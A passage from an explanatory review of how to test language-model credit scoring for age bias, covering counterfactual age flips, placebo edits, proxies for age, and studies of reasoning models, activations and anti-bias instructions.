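| QwQ-32B | 4,984 | 124 (2.5%) | 598 (12.0%) | 595 | 121 |
| DeepSeek-R1-Distill-Qwen-32B | 4,995 | 10 (0.2%) | 483 (9.7%) | 483 | 10 |

Reasoning removed some differences between the male and female versions, but it created many more. The same happened with income and criminal-records data, where the researchers changed sex and race. All three models are related to the Qwen family, so Pan and colleagues also prompted two unrelated models to reason about roughly 1,000 of the credit-card records each. Reasoning created 58 differences and removed none for Google's gemma-2-27B, and it created 251 and removed 33 for Meta's Llama-3.1-8B.

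To see how the differences arose, Pan and colleagues cut each piece of reasoning into ten equal parts and made the model answer after each part. In the pairs where reasoning created a difference, one version of the person usually kept its original prediction while the other drifted towards the opposite one, and the gap between the two probabilities grew as the reasoning went on. In the credit-card data, the average gap in these pairs was at most 0.023 without reasoning and between 0.64 and 0.79 at the end. A model that reasons can therefore give two nearly identical applicants very different scores, which a tester who measured only changed decisions would miss.

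#### Did the customer's sex cause the changes?

Pan and colleagues set the temperature to zero, so random sampling can't explain the extra differences. But they didn't test a placebo edit, such as changing the credit limit by one dollar, which might have created as many differences as changing the customer's sex. Each word in a long chain of reasoning depends on the words before it, so any small change at the start could alter the rest.

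Their calculations show that this is a serious possibility. They estimated how many differences would appear if reasoning changed the answers to the two versions independently, without regard to sex. The estimates were 367 for Qwen3, 2,198 for QwQ and 2,359 for the DeepSeek model, several times the numbers they observed. The large counts alone therefore don't show that the models treated men and women differently.

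The direction of the changes is more informative, because differences unrelated to sex should split about evenly. In the pairs that reasoning created, QwQ predicted default only for the woman in 363 cases and only for the man in 232. That split is far too uneven to be chance, so sex affected some of its answers. The DeepSeek model predicted default only for the man in 276 cases and only for the woman in 207, which is also unlikely to be chance. Qwen3's split, 61 against the man and 44 against the woman, could easily be chance. Even for QwQ, where 12% of decisions changed, the net difference between men and women was only about 2.6% of pairs.

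Another complication is that reasoning changed how often the models predicted default. Without reasoning, the DeepSeek model predicted repayment for both versions of the person in 4,971 of 4,995 pairs. Like Fin-R1, it gave nearly everyone the same answer, so it had little opportunity to treat the two versions differently. With reasoning, it predicted default for both versions in 1,704 pairs, which means many more people could have received different answers for their two versions. QwQ changed in a similar way.

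Qwen3 gives the cleanest comparison because it predicted default at nearly the same rate without reasoning (36% of people) as with it (34%). The number of changed decisions still rose from 24 without reasoning to 106 with it. This is the best evidence in the study that reasoning itself makes credit decisions more sensitive to small changes in the application, though the increase was the smallest of the three.

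If reasoning generally amplifies small differences, it would probably do the same with age. An age test run with reasoning off could then miss most of the changes applicants would experience with it on. The tester should use the lender's setting and include a placebo in that setting, since the placebo results may also become less stable. Pan and colleagues have released their code, prompts and model outputs, so it would be fairly easy to repeat their credit test with age in place of sex.

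### Comparisons between age groups

Some studies report results by age without changing any applicant's age. *Empowering Many, Biasing a Few* (2023), by Feng and colleagues, introduced CALM, a language model fine-tuned for credit and risk assessment, and compared its predictions across real groups of people, including age groups. This comparison measures disparity between groups, so it can't show whether the model used age.

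*CEB* (2024), a collection of bias tests for language models, turned the Taiwan credit-card records into text and asked models to predict default. Two of its three measures for this task compare groups. Demographic parity compares how often the model predicts default in each group, and equalized odds compares its error rates. The main difficulty is how the prompts describe age. In one printed example, the customer is a "young, middle-aged, or old adult (age below 25 or above 40)". The other category is presumably everyone from 25 to 40.

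A 22-year-old and a 70-year-old would therefore get the same description. If the model favours the 25-to-40 group, it might be penalising younger applicants, older applicants or both. *CEB* also uses only 100 samples for each combination of task and social group. With 50 people in each age category, the difference in predicted default rates could be off by about 20 percentage points in either direction. This design can provide little evidence about age.

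For a comparison with conventional methods, there is the random-forest analysis of the German Credit data in *Walk a Mile in Their Shoes*. It looks like an age flip, since it asks how borrowers in one age band would do if they belonged to another. But no single model scores both versions of a person. The method trains a separate random forest on each age band and then runs the borrowers from one band through another band's forest. The figures are the predicted shares of borrowers with good credit:

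| Borrowers | Forest for ages 19–37 | Forest for ages 38–56 | Forest for ages 57–75 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Aged 19–37 | 68% | 75% | 70% |
| Aged 38–56 | 74% | 75% | 71% |
| Aged 57–75 | 68% | 74% | 72% |

The youngest borrowers gain seven points in the middle band's forest, but middle-aged borrowers lose only one point in the young borrowers' forest. They would lose about seven if youth lowered everyone's chances equally. Age may matter mainly for people whose finances resemble those of typical young borrowers. Part of the gap may also be noise, and the paper gives no standard errors for age. The oldest band's forest is the least reliable because it was trained on so few borrowers.

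The forests learned from labels recording whether people repaid, so a lower figure for the young describes how young borrowers behaved in the 1970s. It isn't evidence that a lender or a model treated them unfairly. It could even help a lender argue that a modest difference in scores reflects a real difference in risk.

### Why the results can't be averaged

The table summarizes the results. Only the first two rows report a separate effect of changing a person's age in the prompt, and only the first is about credit alone.

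| Study | Data | Age contrast | Measure | Result |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Chupilkin | One invented credit profile, 18 models | "Young" to "old" | Signed shift on a 0–100 scale, higher is safer | −0.41 (−0.71 to −0.10) |
| Tamkin and colleagues | Invented cases, 70 kinds of decision | Ages 20 to 100 | Straight-line effect on the chance of a favourable decision | Favours younger people |
| Hu and colleagues | German Credit, 11 models | Changed along with sex and race, ages not stated | Share of customers whose answer changed | 9.0% to 95.3%, not separated by attribute |
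| Pan and colleagues | Taiwan credit cards, three main models | None (changed sex) | Decision-change rate | 0.2% to 2.5% without reasoning, 2.1% to 12.0% with it |
| Chafekar and colleagues | German Credit, GPT-4 | None (changed credit history) | Rejection rate | Rose from 39.94% to 89.46% |
| *CEB* | Taiwan credit cards | 25 to 40 (presumably) against everyone else | Mainly group disparity | Can't separate the young from the old |
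| *Walk a Mile in Their Shoes* | German Credit, random forests | Three age bands | Predicted share with good credit | 68% for the youngest, 75% in the middle band's forest |

These numbers measure different things, so they can't be combined directly into one estimate of how strongly language models respond to age. A signed shift of −0.41 points and a decision-change rate of 9% have different units, and converting one into the other requires the individual scores and a cut-off.

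Noise also affects the two measures differently. Random variation in a model's answers tends to cancel out in Chupilkin's average, but it can only increase the instability that Hu and colleagues report. Averaging the two kinds of result would make noisy models look biased.

Even when two studies report signed shifts on the same scale, their results can be averaged meaningfully only if they compare similar ages. A study comparing ages 25 and 45 might find a penalty for younger applicants, while one comparing 45 and 75 might find a penalty for older applicants. The average shift could be close to zero even though both penalties were real. Researchers could combine future tests if each study published every applicant's score at each exact age and after a placebo edit. Others could then calculate the same measure for the same pair of ages in every study.

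## What a shift in the score shows about discrimination

If a tester scores believable pairs and finds a shift clearly larger than the placebo's, the tester can say that the stated age affects this model's scores with this prompt and these records. This causal claim is secure because nothing else in the application changed.

The claim that the model discriminates against older applicants implies several things that a shift in the score alone doesn't show: that they lose loans or money because of the shift, that their repayment record doesn't justify it, and usually also that a real lender's system would behave the same way.

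### How many decisions a shift changes

A small shift changes the decision only for applicants close to the lender's cut-off. Suppose the lender accepts scores of 70 or more, and the word "old" lowers every score by 0.41 points, the average that Chupilkin found. The only people who lose the loan are those who would have scored between 70 and 70.41 as "young" applicants. If 2% of applicants fall within each point near the cut-off, the share who lose the loan is

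$$0.41\times 2\%\approx 0.8\%$$

Out of 10,000 applicants, the lender would refuse 82 more because of one word. If it would otherwise refuse 20% of them, the refusal rate would rise to 20.8%.

More generally, for small shifts,

$$\text{change in approval rate}\approx f(c)\times\bar{d}_c$$

where $f(c)$ is the share of applicants per point near the cut-off $c$, and $\bar{d}_c$ is the signed shift among those applicants. Both numbers can differ a lot from the ones above. Some models return mostly round numbers, for example. If 15% of applicants score exactly 70, and the word "old" moves 41% of them down to 69, the lender refuses an extra 6% of applicants.

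The shift in score near the cut-off can also differ from the average shift across all applicants. *Measuring and Mitigating Racial Disparities in LLMs* (Bowen, Stein and colleagues, 2025) varied the borrower's race in real mortgage applications and found larger differences for riskier loans. If age works the same way, an estimate based on the average shift understates how many decisions change.

A small average shift can also hide large opposite effects. Suppose "old" lowers half the applicants' scores by 5 points and raises the other half's by 4.18. The average shift is still −0.41, and the approval rate still falls by 0.8 percentage points. But 5% of applicants lose the loan and 4.2% gain it, so more than 9% of decisions depend on age. A lender that looked only at its approval rate would see just the 0.8-point fall.

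Chupilkin's age effects also vary across models, with a standard deviation estimated earlier at about 0.7 points. A model one standard deviation below the average would lower the score by 1.1 points, and 2.2% of applicants would lose the loan as a result.

Many lenders also use the score to set the interest rate, so a lower score can cost applicants money even if they are far from the cut-off. The applicant in the opening example scored 78 at age 24 and 74 at age 50, and would get her $10,000 at either age. Suppose each lost point adds 0.1 percentage points to the annual rate. Her four-point drop would raise a 12% rate to 12.4%, and she would repay $12,026 over 36 months instead of $11,957, a difference of $69. A shift of 0.41 points would cost every "old" borrower about $7.

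Loan decisions and prices can show different gaps between groups. Bowen and colleagues found that language models recommended both more refusals and higher interest rates for Black applicants. *Racial Disparities in the U.S. Mortgage Market* reports that, in actual American mortgage lending, minority borrowers had less access to loans than otherwise identical White borrowers, even with the same loan officer, but paid almost the same. Where underwriting was automated, the gap in access was smaller and the gap in cost was slightly larger. A test that records only acceptances and refusals would miss a gap in cost.

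A test that compares only scores could also miss a difference in the reasons a model gives. *Hidden in the Reasons* (Agarwal, Wilson and colleagues, 2026) tested four small open models on 8,373 pairs of mortgage applications. Each pair presented the same finances in two neighbourhoods with similar incomes, one with a large minority population and one mostly White. Mistral refused the two versions at nearly the same rate, but when it refused both, it usually listed more reasons for the one from the minority neighbourhood. Refused applicants rely on these reasons to decide what to fix before they apply again, so an age test should record them.

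### When age predicts default

A lender might answer that a lower score for younger borrowers is accurate because they default more often. Economists call it *statistical discrimination* when a decision-maker treats people according to their group's average because that average helps predict something about them. They distinguish it from *taste-based discrimination*, where a decision-maker gives up profit to avoid dealing with a group.

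Default rates by age are not enough to support this answer. In the data from *How Data Quality Affects Machine Learning Models for Credit Risk Assessment*, younger borrowers defaulted slightly more often, but they also tended to have shorter credit histories, which the application already states. Changing the applicant's age leaves the credit history the same, so the resulting shift in the score should be compared with the effect of age on repayment after accounting for the other entries in the application.

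To estimate how default risk changes with age, the tester fits a conventional model to a large set of past loans, using age and the same entries that appear in the prompt. The model should represent age as a curve or as several bands, so that the estimated effect of age can differ between young, middle-aged and old borrowers. The tester then uses the model to predict each borrower's probability of default at both ages. The tester also has to convert the language model's scores into probabilities of default, by checking how often borrowers with each score defaulted.

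Let $p(a,x)$ be the probability estimated from repayment data for a borrower of age $a$ with other entries $x$, and $q(a,x)$ the converted score from the language model. The part of the model's age effect that the data do not support is

$$\left[q(a',x)-q(a,x)\right]-\left[p(a',x)-p(a,x)\right]$$

Suppose a borrower's age is changed from 45 to 25. The default risk estimated from repayment data rises from 4.0% to 4.8%, while the language model's estimate rises from 4.0% to 7.0%. The repayment data then support 0.8 percentage points of the model's 3-point increase, and the other 2.2 points are excess.

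Distinguishing a default rate of 4.0% from one of 4.8% with 80% power takes about 10,300 borrowers in each age group, even before adjusting for other entries. The German Credit file, with 1,000 loans, is far too small, but the Taiwan and Home Credit files might be large enough.

The repayment data can also be misleading. They usually cover only people who got a loan, so if a lender used to demand more from young applicants, the young borrowers in its records are unusually safe, and the data understate the risk of lending to other young people. The data may also omit something the prompt states, such as the applicant's savings. The estimated effect of age will then include part of the effect of having little saved, and the tester would excuse too large a penalty for youth.

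*How Much Does Racial Bias Affect Mortgage Lending?* found that recorded risk factors explained most of the racial gap in mortgage refusals in the United States. Factors missing from the researchers' data explained at least some of the remaining one or two percentage points.

The direction of the shift is easier to check than its size. Chupilkin's models gave "old" applicants lower scores on average, but the repayment data discussed so far mostly show more default among the young. A lender would therefore need separate evidence that its older borrowers were riskier to justify the lower scores.

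Even if the model's age effect matches the data exactly, using age may be unfair. In the example, 952 of every 1,000 25-year-olds would repay, and a lender that prices by age charges them for the 48 who wouldn't. They can't change their age, whereas someone with late payments had some control over paying on time. On the other hand, every credit score judges people partly by how similar people behaved, and ignoring age would make 45-year-olds pay for some of the 25-year-olds' extra defaults. With equal numbers of borrowers at the two ages, a single price would have to cover a default rate of 4.4%.

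A match therefore shows that the model doesn't exaggerate the risk of lending to young people. Whether a lender should charge them for that risk is a moral question that can't be resolved with better data, and the law sets its own limits on doing so.

### When the age flip and approval rates disagree

A model can pass an age flip and still approve far fewer young people than old ones, or fail the flip and approve both groups equally often. In the invented example below, 100 younger and 100 older people apply to each of two lenders. At each lender, 40 of the younger applicants and 70 of the older ones have strong finances.

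Model A approves everyone with strong finances and nobody else. Model B approves everyone with strong finances and also half of the younger applicants with weak finances.

| | Model A | Model B |
|---|---|---|
| Younger applicants approved | 40% | 70% |
| Older applicants approved | 70% | 70% |
| Group disparity in approvals | 30 points | 0 points |
| Decision-change rate in the age flip | 0% | 22.5% |

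The last figure for Model B covers 30 younger applicants who would lose the loan if they were older and 15 older applicants who would get it if they were younger.

The conflict remains when we compare error rates instead of approval rates. *LLMs Are Not a Silver Bullet* (Li, Zhang and colleagues, 2026), which compares methods for reducing bias, uses several group measures. One, the equal opportunity difference, looks only at people who deserve the favourable prediction, here those who would repay. Suppose 95% of applicants with strong finances and 80% of those with weak finances would repay. Model A then approves 44% of the younger applicants who would repay and 73% of the older ones, although it never uses age.

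American mortgage lending is a real example of a large disparity between groups in which unequal treatment played a limited role, according to *How Much Does Racial Bias Affect Mortgage Lending?* The paper reports that minority applicants tended to have lower credit scores and higher leverage (more debt relative to the property's value). Someone who worries about access to credit might still object to Model A, but its lender can't close the gap between age groups without changing what counts as strong finances or treating the groups differently.

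Pan and colleagues' experiment on models that reason before answering seems to show the same conflict. Reasoning raised the decision-change rate in all nine combinations of model and dataset, but it widened what they call group disparity in four, narrowed it in four and left it unchanged in one. For example, when QwQ predicted incomes, reasoning raised the share of changed predictions from 3.2% to 9.0% but narrowed the gap between men and women from 2.1 percentage points to 0.4.

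This gap is the number of pairs that favour the man minus the number that favour the woman, as a share of all pairs. It does not compare real men with real women, because every person appears once as each sex and the two groups have identical finances. Reasoning made QwQ's income predictions change with sex more often, but it also made the changes less one-sided. An age test can give the same two results. To find out whether it approves older and younger applicants at different rates, a lender has to compare its real applicants.

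### Can anyone change only a person's age?

Some philosophers and legal scholars object to the idea behind the test. They argue that an experimenter cannot change a person's social category while keeping the rest of the person the same.

Kohler-Hausmann (2019), in *Eddie Murphy and the Dangers of Counterfactual Causal Thinking*, makes this case for race. The usual interpretation of experiments that change only a person's race treats race like a drug given to one of two otherwise identical people. Kohler-Hausmann replies that the two people are never identical apart from race, because race changes what the rest of their record means. In a city with segregated schools, an employer may read the same high-school diploma differently for a Black applicant and a White one. Likewise, a man and a woman who apply for a job in identical skirts differ in more than their sex.

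Kohler-Hausmann extended her argument to algorithms with the philosopher Lily Hu in *What's Sex Got to Do With Fair Machine Learning?* (2020). They focus on *modularity*, the assumption in causal models that each causal link can change without disturbing the others. They argue that many supposed effects of sex are part of what it means to be a man or a woman in a particular society. In the Berkeley admissions example, these might include the choice of department. If so, there is no separate attribute called "sex" that a tester can change while holding its effects fixed.

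Kohler-Hausmann still considers audit studies "important and valuable". She thinks they can reveal discrimination, even though they don't isolate race, because most people agree that the two applicants deserve the same response. She gives the example of a lawsuit over admissions at Harvard. The plaintiffs' expert estimated that an Asian-American man with a 25% chance of admission would have had a chance of more than 36% if the university had treated him as White, and more than 95% if it had treated him as African-American. People who accept those estimates can still disagree about whether the policy was discriminatory.

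The objection applies only partly to age. Much of what "old" means is social, including when people retire and how much they should have saved. The $5,000 in savings in the opening example works like the diploma. But being 50 also means having been born 50 years ago, which is true in any society. This is why an age flip can create impossible applicants, whatever people think of the old.

The main reply, from Weinberger (2023) in *Signal Manipulation and the Causal Analysis of Racial Discrimination*, is that these tests change a signal of the category, such as the name on a résumé, and don't have to change the category itself. He takes up Kohler-Hausmann's example of an imaginary society in which commoners step off the pavement for Royals, who wear purple capes. If a commoner puts on a cape and other commoners now step aside, this shows that people in that society treat the two groups differently,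 although it doesn't explain why Royals have privileges.

A language model sees only the text of an application, and a tester can change the two digits of the applicant's age and nothing else. The tester therefore doesn't need a theory of what age is to claim that the score fell because the application said "50" instead of "24".

Deciding what to call the result is harder. In *What Is Perceived When Race Is Perceived and Why It Matters*, Hu and Kohler-Hausmann (2024) respond to a similar defence of discrimination studies, that they vary only the decision-maker's perception of race. They argue that perceiving someone's race often involves forming beliefs about other things, such as their social and economic position, so researchers have to decide which of these beliefs to count as part of the effect they want to measure. Researchers testing for age bias face the same choice when a higher age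 makes the applicant's savings look small. Hu and Kohler-Hausmann think such tests are possible, provided researchers state what they take the category to be and what they consider fair treatment.

In *Modeling Discrimination with Causal Abstraction*, Mossé, Schechtman and colleagues (2025) try to keep the causal account without treating race as separate from everything else. They compare race to colour. If a bird pecks at anything red, we can say that red causes the pecking, even though every red object is also a specific shade, such as crimson or scarlet. Similarly, race can be a cause at a general level while consisting of names, appearance and schooling at a more detailed level.

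Being "old" has a single effect on a score only if the different ways of making an applicant older have similar effects. Changing "Greg" to "Jamal" on a résumé may not have the same effect as changing "Harvard" to "Howard", a historically Black university. Similarly, "50", "80" and "retired" could each change a credit score by a different amount.

Mossé and colleagues also ask whom the altered record describes. It may describe an unusual group of people, or nobody at all, as with the 20-year-old who has spent seven years in the same job. An unusual group can still be worth testing if there is a good argument that its members deserve equal treatment. If the record describes nobody, there is no one the model could treat unfairly.

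*A New Paradigm for Counterfactual Reasoning in Fairness and Recourse* (2024) avoids assuming modularity by using "backtracking" counterfactuals, which leave the causal laws intact and trace a change back to the earlier circumstances that would have had to be different. For age, this would mean comparing the applicant with a version born in another year, whose work and credit history would also differ. This comparison is closer to measuring the total effect of age than to changing only the age on the application.

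On balance, Weinberger's reply holds for the claim that the model responds to stated age. The objection still matters if a tester calls this response "discrimination", because the term also implies that the two applicants deserved the same score. The tester should then explain why a 24-year-old and a 50-year-old with the same entries deserve equal treatment. Equal treatment is easier to defend for a clean payment record than for $5,000 in savings.

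### From a test prompt to a lender's system

Chupilkin notes that what his results mean for access to credit depends on how lenders use the models. A published test might not predict what the same model does with a different prompt. Agarwal and colleagues added instructions against bias to their prompts, including one to ignore the neighbourhood completely. The instructions did not reliably reduce the differences, and some increased them.

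The choice of model matters at least as much. For applications from New York, Llama-3.1-8B's refusal rate was 20.6 percentage points higher when the applicant's neighbourhood was mainly Hispanic than when it was mostly White. A version of that model fine-tuned for finance had a gap of 13.1 points, and Mistral had almost no gap in most comparisons. If age effects vary as much, a lender can't rely on a test of another model, even a closely related one.

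The applicants in a test may also differ from the lender's. Agarwal and colleagues used only applications that real lenders had refused. These were probably closer to a typical cut-off than most applications are, so the same models might show smaller gaps across all applicants. Li and colleagues found that the make-up of the test data also affected group measures. When they used equal numbers from each group and outcome instead of realistic proportions, the measured fairness of language-model methods improved by 36% to 138%. (Since zero is a perfect score on these measures, an improvement above 100% makes sense only if they divided the change by the smaller value.) Their tasks included predicting credit-card default, with age as the protected attribute.

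It also matters whether the test resembles the lender's task. The prompts in *Hidden in the Reasons* included the applicant's income, debts and loan size but no credit score or employment history, so it is not surprising that the models' reasons for refusal matched the real lenders' reasons poorly. Bowen and colleagues found that recommendations made without information about race correlated strongly with real lenders' decisions. This makes it more plausible that their results would carry over to lending, although two systems can agree on most applicants and still treat race or age differently.

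Finally, the model's score may be only one part of the decision. Suppose a lender combines it with a conventional score on the same scale and gives the model's score a weight of 20%. A shift of 0.41 points in the model's score then shifts the combined score by 0.08 points. If 2% of applicants fall within each point near the cut-off, this changes about 0.16% of decisions instead of 0.8%. Other arrangements could make the effect larger. If the lender first rejects everyone the model scores below 70, an applicant whose score falls to 69 is rejected even with a good conventional score.

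A lender can avoid much of this guesswork by running past applications through its complete system, once with each age, using the live prompt and its real rules for approval and pricing. It should compare the final decisions and interest rates as well as the scores. If loan officers can overrule the system, the lender also needs to know how often they overrule it for applicants of different ages, which an automated test can't show.

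## Why an unchanged score does not rule out age bias

The easiest way to pass an age flip is to delete the age from every application. Both copies of an application are then identical, so apart from random variation, they get the same score, and the signed shift, absolute shift and decision-change rate are all zero. This is true regardless of how the lender's older and younger applicants fare.

### How other entries reveal age

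A model that can't see age may still respond to it through proxies. Three entries in the German Credit data show how:

| Entry | What it suggests about age | Why a lender might want it anyway |
|---|---|---|
| At least seven years in the present job | Almost certainly 22 or older | Steady income |
| Owns a home | Probably not in the early twenties | Wealth |
| Several credits at this bank | Has had time to borrow repeatedly | A record of repayment |

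Someone who has just started a job, rents and has never borrowed from the bank before is probably younger. The same description could fit a 50-year-old who has just moved to the area, and the model would score the two alike. But if the description fits far more young applicants than old ones, most of the people who lose points for it will be young.

Removing age can even make a proxy count for more. Suppose the true risk of default, in percentage points, depends on years in the job $x$ and age $a$:

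$$\text{risk}=\alpha+\beta x+\gamma a$$

Suppose also that applicants are on average $\delta$ years older for each extra year in the job. If the lender deletes age and trains a linear model on repayment records, the weight on years in the job changes from $\beta$ to $\beta+\gamma\delta$. With $\beta=-0.3$, $\gamma=-0.1$ and $\delta=1.5$, the weight changes from −0.3 to −0.45, and a third of the new weight comes from age. In the Federal Reserve Board's model, the length of a credit history was partly a proxy for age in this way.

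A zero-shot model may also penalise a proxy for age too heavily, which an age flip would not detect. Suppose the model deducts 10 points for less than a year in the job, when repayment data support deducting only 4. If half of the younger applicants and a tenth of the older ones have been in their jobs for less than a year, the 6 unsupported points lower the younger group's average score by 3 points and the older group's by 0.6.

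The tester can measure how much the other entries reveal about age by trying to predict age from them. *Certifying and removing disparate impact* (Feldman, Friedler and colleagues, 2014) proposed a test of this kind for apparently neutral procedures that produce very different outcomes for different groups. For German Credit, the tester would train a conventional model on some of the borrowers to predict whether a person is over 25, then check its predictions on the rest. Plain accuracy is misleading because always answering "over 25" is right for 81% of the borrowers. *Balanced accuracy* averages the share of correct predictions in each group, so always answering "over 25" scores only 50%. A result well above 50% means that the other entries still carry information about age after the age itself is deleted.

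Leaving out one entry at a time helps to show which ones reveal age, although housing may still reveal much of what years in the job did. It is also worth asking the language model, in a separate prompt, to guess each applicant's age. Neither check shows that the model uses this information about age when it scores the loan.

*Individually Fair Gradient Boosting* (2021) used a similar prediction to reduce the dependence on age. It fitted a regression to find the combination of German Credit entries most closely related to age. It then trained a model to give similar answers to people who differed mainly in that combination. The largest gap between age groups fell from 0.310 to 0.185, while balanced accuracy fell only from 0.723 to 0.715. Removing the combination from the data worked less well.

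Language models can also pick up clues to age that a conventional scorecard doesn't use, such as a first name that was popular 70 years ago. Bowen and colleagues tested names as a signal of race in their mortgage study. When applications didn't state race, GPT-4 Turbo approved applicants with distinctively Black names 1.3 percentage points less often than those with White names, and recommended interest rates 0.10 points higher for them. Both gaps were much larger when applications stated the applicant's race.

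Deleting the attribute can therefore help. In a separate test on 1,000 real loans, Bowen and colleagues compared the interest rates GPT-4 Turbo recommended for Black and White borrowers, after accounting for credit score, debts and loan size relative to the property's value. The recommended rates for Black borrowers were 0.43 points higher when the prompt stated their race and 0.055 points higher when it didn't. The second gap could easily be due to chance, though the data are also consistent with a true gap of up to about 0.15 points.

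The results were worse for a lender in Southern Europe. *Algorithmic Fairness as a Risk-Management Problem in Banking and Insurance* (2026) trained models on 20,000 of its applications without using sensitive attributes. With logistic regression, a disadvantaged group received favourable predictions only 67% as often as other applicants. With a neural network, which predicted default better, the figure was 58%. Even among people who would repay, the regression's rate of favourable predictions was 16.5 percentage points lower for the disadvantaged group. The study had to infer group membership from surnames and postcodes, so these figures are rough, and they don't directly measure age bias. But they suggest that a more powerful model can widen a gap even when it isn't given the sensitive attribute.

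### A simulation in which only one model passed

The credit-scoring experiment in *Simulating counterfactuals* shows how much age bias a test can miss when it changes only the applicant's age. The researchers wrote the causal model themselves, trained three conventional models to predict default, and tested each on 1,000 simulated applicants.

Model A could use everything, including gender and ethnicity. Model B could use everything except those two, so it still had the applicant's address, marital status, number of children and age. Model C could use only entries that directly cause default in the simulation: income, savings, loan amount, housing, education, type of job and length of employment. (Ethnicity was also a direct cause, but model C couldn't see it.)

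For each applicant, the test used every combination of gender and ethnicity. It held the other direct causes of default fixed but let the changes in gender and ethnicity alter entries such as the address. It then measured the difference between the highest and lowest predicted probabilities of default.

| | Model A | Model B | Model C |
|---|---|---|---|
| Applicants with no difference | 18% | 27% | 100% |
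| Applicants with a difference below 0.01 | 90% | 94% | 100% |
| Largest difference | 0.57 | 0.25 | 0 |

Changing only an applicant's gender or ethnicity would not have changed model B's predictions, because neither was an input. In the simulation, however, predicted risk differed for 73% of applicants. Most differences were tiny, with a median of 0.0003, but one applicant's predicted risk varied by 25 percentage points. The address was a useful proxy for ethnicity because ethnicity affected default in the simulation and could also affect where people lived.

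Model C, on the other hand, was bound to pass because the test held fixed every entry it received. Its passing indicates fairness only if one accepts those entries as fair reasons for a decision. Model C would also have passed if age had been the sensitive attribute, even though it used length of employment and housing. A tester who considers those two entries unfair proxies for age would have to let them change too, and might then find a large difference.

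### Equal decisions from a model that sees the attribute

A model can also pass the test when the application clearly indicates the attribute being tested. Tripathy and Buckmann (2026), in *Fair outputs, Biased Internals*, gave Google's Gemma-3-12B 1,500 pairs of invented mortgage applications. The two applications in each pair had the same finances and county, but one had a name associated with Black Americans and the other a name associated with White Americans.

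Gemma approved 27.27% of the applications with White names and 27.13% of those with Black names. Its decisions differed in only 22 pairs, 12 in favour of the White name and 10 in favour of the Black name, a split consistent with chance (p = 0.83). The 95% confidence interval for the gap runs from roughly 0.5 percentage points in favour of Black names to 0.7 in favour of White names. The model's confidence in its decisions was also about the same for both, so there was no sign of a shift too small to change a decision. It approved applicants with good credit scores more often, so its decisions did depend on the content of the applications.

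Tripathy and Buckmann then examined the model's *activations*, the long lists of numbers that each layer of a language model passes to the next as it processes text. For each pair of applications, they subtracted the activations for the White-named one from those for the Black-named one, then averaged the differences over all pairs. The size of the average difference grew from almost nothing in the first layer to about 1,200 in the second-to-last, then fell to about 8 in the last.

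To test whether this difference could affect decisions, they added multiples of it to the activations while the model processed an application. For 32 approved applications with White names, a large enough shift towards the pattern for Black names in some of the middle layers turned almost all the approvals into refusals. Shifting the activations the other way for approved applications with Black names had little effect, as did attempts to turn refusals into approvals. A second model, Qwen2.5-14B, also treated the two groups equally in its decisions, but shifting its activations changed decisions mainly for applications with Black names.

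The strongest push was 40 times the average difference between the two kinds of name, so no real name would have such an effect. As a placebo, the researchers used differences between names associated with the same race. These changed far fewer decisions, but they were also much smaller, which may partly explain the contrast. The experiment shows that the model's decisions are sensitive to race-related information inside it, but not that this information affected applicants under the original prompt.

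Representing an applicant's age is not unequal treatment in itself. A model that reads "50" has to represent it somehow, and two applicants who get the same decision for the same reasons have little to complain about. But the equal treatment may not last. Tripathy and Buckmann found that changes to the instructions or some further training could disrupt equal treatment and produce a racial gap in approvals. A score change of zero therefore applies only to the model and prompt that the tester used.

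They recommend testing a model's internal workings as well as its decisions, and mention age as one attribute to examine. A tester could compare the activations for "25" and "45" in the same way. This requires access to those internal workings, which a lender that rents a commercial model usually doesn't have.

### Telling the model to ignore the attribute

If a model responds to an attribute, the easiest remedy is to tell it not to. Bowen and colleagues tried this with GPT-4 Turbo on 1,000 real mortgage applications. They gave each application three different credit scores and described the applicant as either Black or White. Without the instruction, the model approved Black applicants 8.5 percentage points less often than White applicants and recommended interest rates 0.35 percentage points higher. Adding "You should use no bias in making this decision" before each question eliminated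 the gap in approvals, but a gap of 0.14 percentage points in interest rates remained.

An instruction to comply with fair-lending laws worked less well, cutting the approval gap by about 70% and the interest-rate gap by about 30%. Most of the reduction in the approval gap came from approving fewer White applicants. Their approval rate fell by 4.2 points, while the rate for Black applicants rose by 1.9 points. A tester should therefore report how an instruction changes each group's results as well as the gap between them.

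Cook and Kazinnik (2025), in *Social Group Bias in AI Finance*, warn against relying on prompts. They also tested mortgage decisions for racial bias, but in a different way:

| | Bowen and colleagues | Cook and Kazinnik |
|---|---|---|
| Models | Eight, but only GPT-4 Turbo with the instruction | Five open models |
| Applications | 1,000 real ones, with altered credit scores | 197 simulated ones |
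| Signal of race | Stated, or implied by name or city | Stated, or implied by university |
| Instruction against bias | Tested | Not tested in the main experiments |
| Examined activations | No | Yes |

When given an applicant's race and full finances, the five models Cook and Kazinnik tested recommended average rates between 0.05 and 0.32 points higher for Black applicants. They traced information about race through the models' layers and concluded that the bias was deeply embedded, so an instruction might mask it without removing it. They then adjusted the activations to counteract the race signal, which reduced the gap in rates by about a third on average and by around 70% at best. They chose the adjustment strength that worked best on the profiles they were testing, so it may reduce the gap less for new applicants.

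The two studies are compatible. Bowen and colleagues showed that an instruction can change one model's recommendations, and Cook and Kazinnik give a reason to doubt that the change is permanent. Cook and Kazinnik's evidence doesn't show that the instruction fails, and on interest rates the instruction produced a larger reduction in GPT-4 Turbo than their own method did on average. But Agarwal and colleagues found no reliable improvement from instructions in small open models, so an instruction that works on one model may fail on another.

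Both audits tested these remedies only for race, so it is still unclear whether they work for age. Bowen and colleagues tested age separately on GPT-4 Turbo, without an instruction against bias. The model approved 70-year-olds 1.6 percentage points less often than otherwise identical 30-year-olds and recommended interest rates 0.17 percentage points higher. The differences between 50-year-olds and 30-year-olds were much smaller. All the loans were 30-year mortgages, which a 70-year-old would finish repaying at 100, so the model may have reacted to the length of the loan.

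An instruction to avoid bias might work less well for age than for race. A model may treat race as irrelevant to a loan but a 70-year-old's age as a legitimate concern. If so, telling it to "use no bias" would change little. Telling it to ignore age could even draw its attention to the applicant's age.

To test this, the lender needs to score each applicant at both ages, with and without the instruction. If changing the age from 30 to 70 lowers the score by 4 points without the instruction and by 1 point with it, the instruction has removed 3 points of the penalty. The same four scores show whether the instruction raised the score at 70 or lowered the score at 30.

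### What to check after a zero

A result of zero is only informative if the sample was large enough to detect a shift that matters. If no decision changes in $n$ pairs, the true decision-change rate $p$ could still be as high as the value that solves

$$(1-p)^n=0.05,\qquad\text{which is roughly}\quad p=\frac{3}{n}$$

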